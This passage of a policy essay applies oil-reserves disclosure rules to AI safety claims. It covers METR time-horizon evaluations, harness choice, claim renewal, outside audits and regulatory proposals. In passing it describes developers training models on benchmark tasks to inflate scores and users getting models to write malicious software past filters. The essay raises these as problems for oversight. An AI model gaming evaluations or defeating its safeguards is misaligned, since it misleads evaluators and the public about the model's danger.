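But a committee would have to choose the harness, whereas a price comes from a market. The committee's choice would suit some companies' models better than others. A fixed harness could also understate a model's danger by leaving out a setting that a criminal would turn on. METR avoids this by trying each new model on a small set of tasks and choosing a harness that suits it. A standard would need results from a fixed harness to compare models and from the best available harness to judge how dangerous each one is.

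### Changing, withdrawing and renewing a claim

In 1998, Shell told investors only that it had "refined" its estimation methods. A stricter rule would have required it to disclose how many barrels the change added. A similar rule for AI would require a developer that changes a test, threshold or scoring method to publish the result under both the old and new versions.

METR came close to this in January 2026. It expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and kept the old results on its website. It explained that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR gave less detail about a correction in March, recording in its log only that it had fixed a mistake "that affected our measurements".

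Recalculating past results takes time, since METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and some older models are no longer available to test. A reasonable compromise would be to retest at least one earlier model whenever a method changes, which would show the size of the effect without repeating every past test.

Developers should also have to withdraw a claim when it no longer qualifies. If a company has stated that its model cannot write a certain kind of malicious software and a customer then gets it to do so, the company should correct the statement promptly rather than wait until it is "absolutely clear" that the claim is wrong, which was roughly Shell's standard for removing Gorgon. Because publishing the correction could draw attackers to the weakness, the developer could tell a regulator at once and the public after a fixed period. That period should allow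 time to repair the fault but be short enough that the company can't delay in the hope of better news.

A ban on offsetting would stop a developer from using good results on one danger to excuse bad results on another. Shell's managers hoped that a billion barrels of fuel gas would make up for a billion doubtful barrels elsewhere. An AI developer might similarly publish an average safety score in which excellent results in cybersecurity mask a failure in biology. The ban would need an exception for protections against the same danger, because they work together. A model that can explain how to make a toxin may be safe to release if a filter reliably blocks the explanation. The developer should have to test the model and the filter together, since the same trick might defeat both.

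Safety claims should expire as well. An oil company reviews its reserves every year and normally removes a location that is still undrilled after five. AI claims go out of date much faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months in METR's original chart. METR's published observations about Mythos 5.2 dated from 47 days earlier. At the chart's pace, the length of task leading models could complete would have grown by about 30% in those 47 days.

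A finished model does not improve by itself, but people find better ways to use it. A claim about it could lapse when the developer gives it new tools, when an outsider gets a much better result from it, or after six months, whichever comes first. Frequent renewals could overwhelm the few qualified evaluators. METR warns that its published time horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without one. If renewal became a formality, an expiry date would give readers false confidence, so a standard should probably tie expiry more to events like these than to fixed dates.

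### Signatures and outside reports

A rule like the one for mining companies would make a named, qualified person sign each major safety claim, with a description of the evidence behind it. The signer would then have a personal reason to resist pressure from managers.

AI evaluation has no established profession to supply the signers. The Society of Petroleum Engineers expects its auditors to have ten years' experience, but METR introduced its time-horizon measure only in March 2025. If only one person signs, that employee could also become a scapegoat for a decision executives made.

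A public record of forecasts might be a better qualification than years of service. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest measured horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March she had written that her software forecasts already looked "much too conservative". One miss is little evidence of skill either way, but after 50 such forecasts an employer or regulator could check whether the outcomes a forecaster called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

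Outside reports would be more useful if they showed, as outside reserves reports must, how much the evaluator had been able to check. METR (2026) disclosed this for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a predecessor of Mythos 5.2. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

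A reserves-style rule would require those facts in every outside report and stop a developer from editing the conclusions. Commercial secrecy is the main difficulty. For its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR kept the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. That is a good minimum, but a regulator with access to the full report could also check whether the company had removed only what it needed to.

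### Fixed methods and training for the test

The SEC's 1978 definition stayed in force after the methods it was written for had become outdated, and methods for measuring AI become outdated much faster. Fourteen months after METR introduced its time horizon measure, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure the strongest models.

METR's original method also made the doubtful assumption that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human is an equal increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a regulator had written the 2025 curve into law, developers would have been required to repeat this error.

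By November 2026, METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reported that in one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. The older tests, which a computer could score, would not have revealed that weakness.

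An official test would also give developers a strong reason to train for it. An AI developer can train a model on tasks like those in a benchmark, while an oil company has no comparable way to improve a reservoir's flow test results. A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's score. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes readers for drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. It also points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, solved almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours. A developer that trained for a handful of the longer tasks could have raised the horizon considerably without making the model much better at other work.

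Regulators could reduce both problems by setting the standard of evidence and letting companies choose their tests, as the SEC did in 2008. They could also require some secret tasks and replace them regularly. METR already keeps some of its tasks private. But companies are harder to compare when they choose their own tests, and outsiders cannot check secret tasks for faults. The best compromise would probably be a short list of official tests for comparing companies, with the choice of method left open for judging danger.

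### Existing proposals

Three recent proposals would each supply part of such a standard:

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Any company that develops or uses AI, voluntarily | Important risks, opportunities and effects on society, with measures the company chooses |
| Strauss and colleagues | Listed companies, and more of the large private ones | Serious AI incidents as they happen, and AI risks once a year |
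| Amodei | Developers of the most advanced models | Risk assessments, with outside testing and audits |

*AI Disclosure Recommendations*, a draft published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI in July 2026, covers a company's governance, strategy, risk management and performance measures. It suggests that companies disclose how likely their AI risks are, who audits their systems, and what would trigger a report to the board or the public. It also covers how AI results affect executives' performance reviews. It would have been useful to ask Shell how its reserves figures affected its own executives' reviews.

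The draft does not create a new standard or requirements. It tells companies to leave out anything that is not "material", meaning important enough to influence a reader's decisions. Two developers could both follow it and publish measures that nobody could compare. The SEC's rule on internal controls for reserves has the same weakness.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the SEC's existing powers to require disclosures about AI. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report a material cyberattack within four business days and describe each year how they manage such risks. The proposal would add similar duties for AI, covering events such as systematic model failures and major outages. The 7,856 filings about AI that the researchers reviewed, from 1,741 companies, dealt almost entirely with business deals and financial results,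 not risks.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to report material impacts, "not abstract capabilities". Investors, courts and legislators already understand a lost customer or a lawsuit, while a benchmark score may mean little to them. But reserves are a forecast, and the SEC requires companies to report them before they extract the oil. A system based on incidents would reveal a catastrophic risk only after something had gone wrong.

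A risk can also matter much less to investors than to the public. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion a year. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its shareholders cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is at most $500 million a year. The Partnership on AI tries to address this by treating effects on society as material in themselves, but US securities law is mainly concerned with investors.

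Private ownership of the leading AI developers is now less of an obstacle to such a standard. In 2025, Strauss and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were private and did not have to file annual reports with the SEC. They wanted Congress to reverse changes from 2012 that had made it easier for large companies to stay private. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so at least one leading developer now comes under the SEC's disclosure rules.

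The SEC's disclosure rules still contain nothing specific to AI. According to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), the SEC relies on its general bans on fraud and misleading statements. The SEC's main concern has been "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do. That concern does not cover a developer that understates a danger. The SEC's Investment Advisory Committee asked it for guidance on AI disclosure, including how boards oversee AI. Nelson Mullins, a law firm, reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins replied that investors could rely on the existing "principles-based rules".

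Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to act instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government influence over the general pace of development. Rules like those for reserves would fit the first three. For example, a law that requires risk assessments could also state how confident a developer must be before it calls a model safe. The limits on speed have no parallel in the reserves rules, because the SEC never told oil companies how fast to drill. They could still give evaluators more time to finish testing one model before the company uses it to build the next.

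Amodei has an obvious interest in the rules his company's competitors would have to follow. That does not make his proposals wrong, but it is a reason to have someone else write the definitions, just as the SEC wrote the reserves definitions after hearing from the oil companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, may try to pass a bill, but the White House could oppose it.
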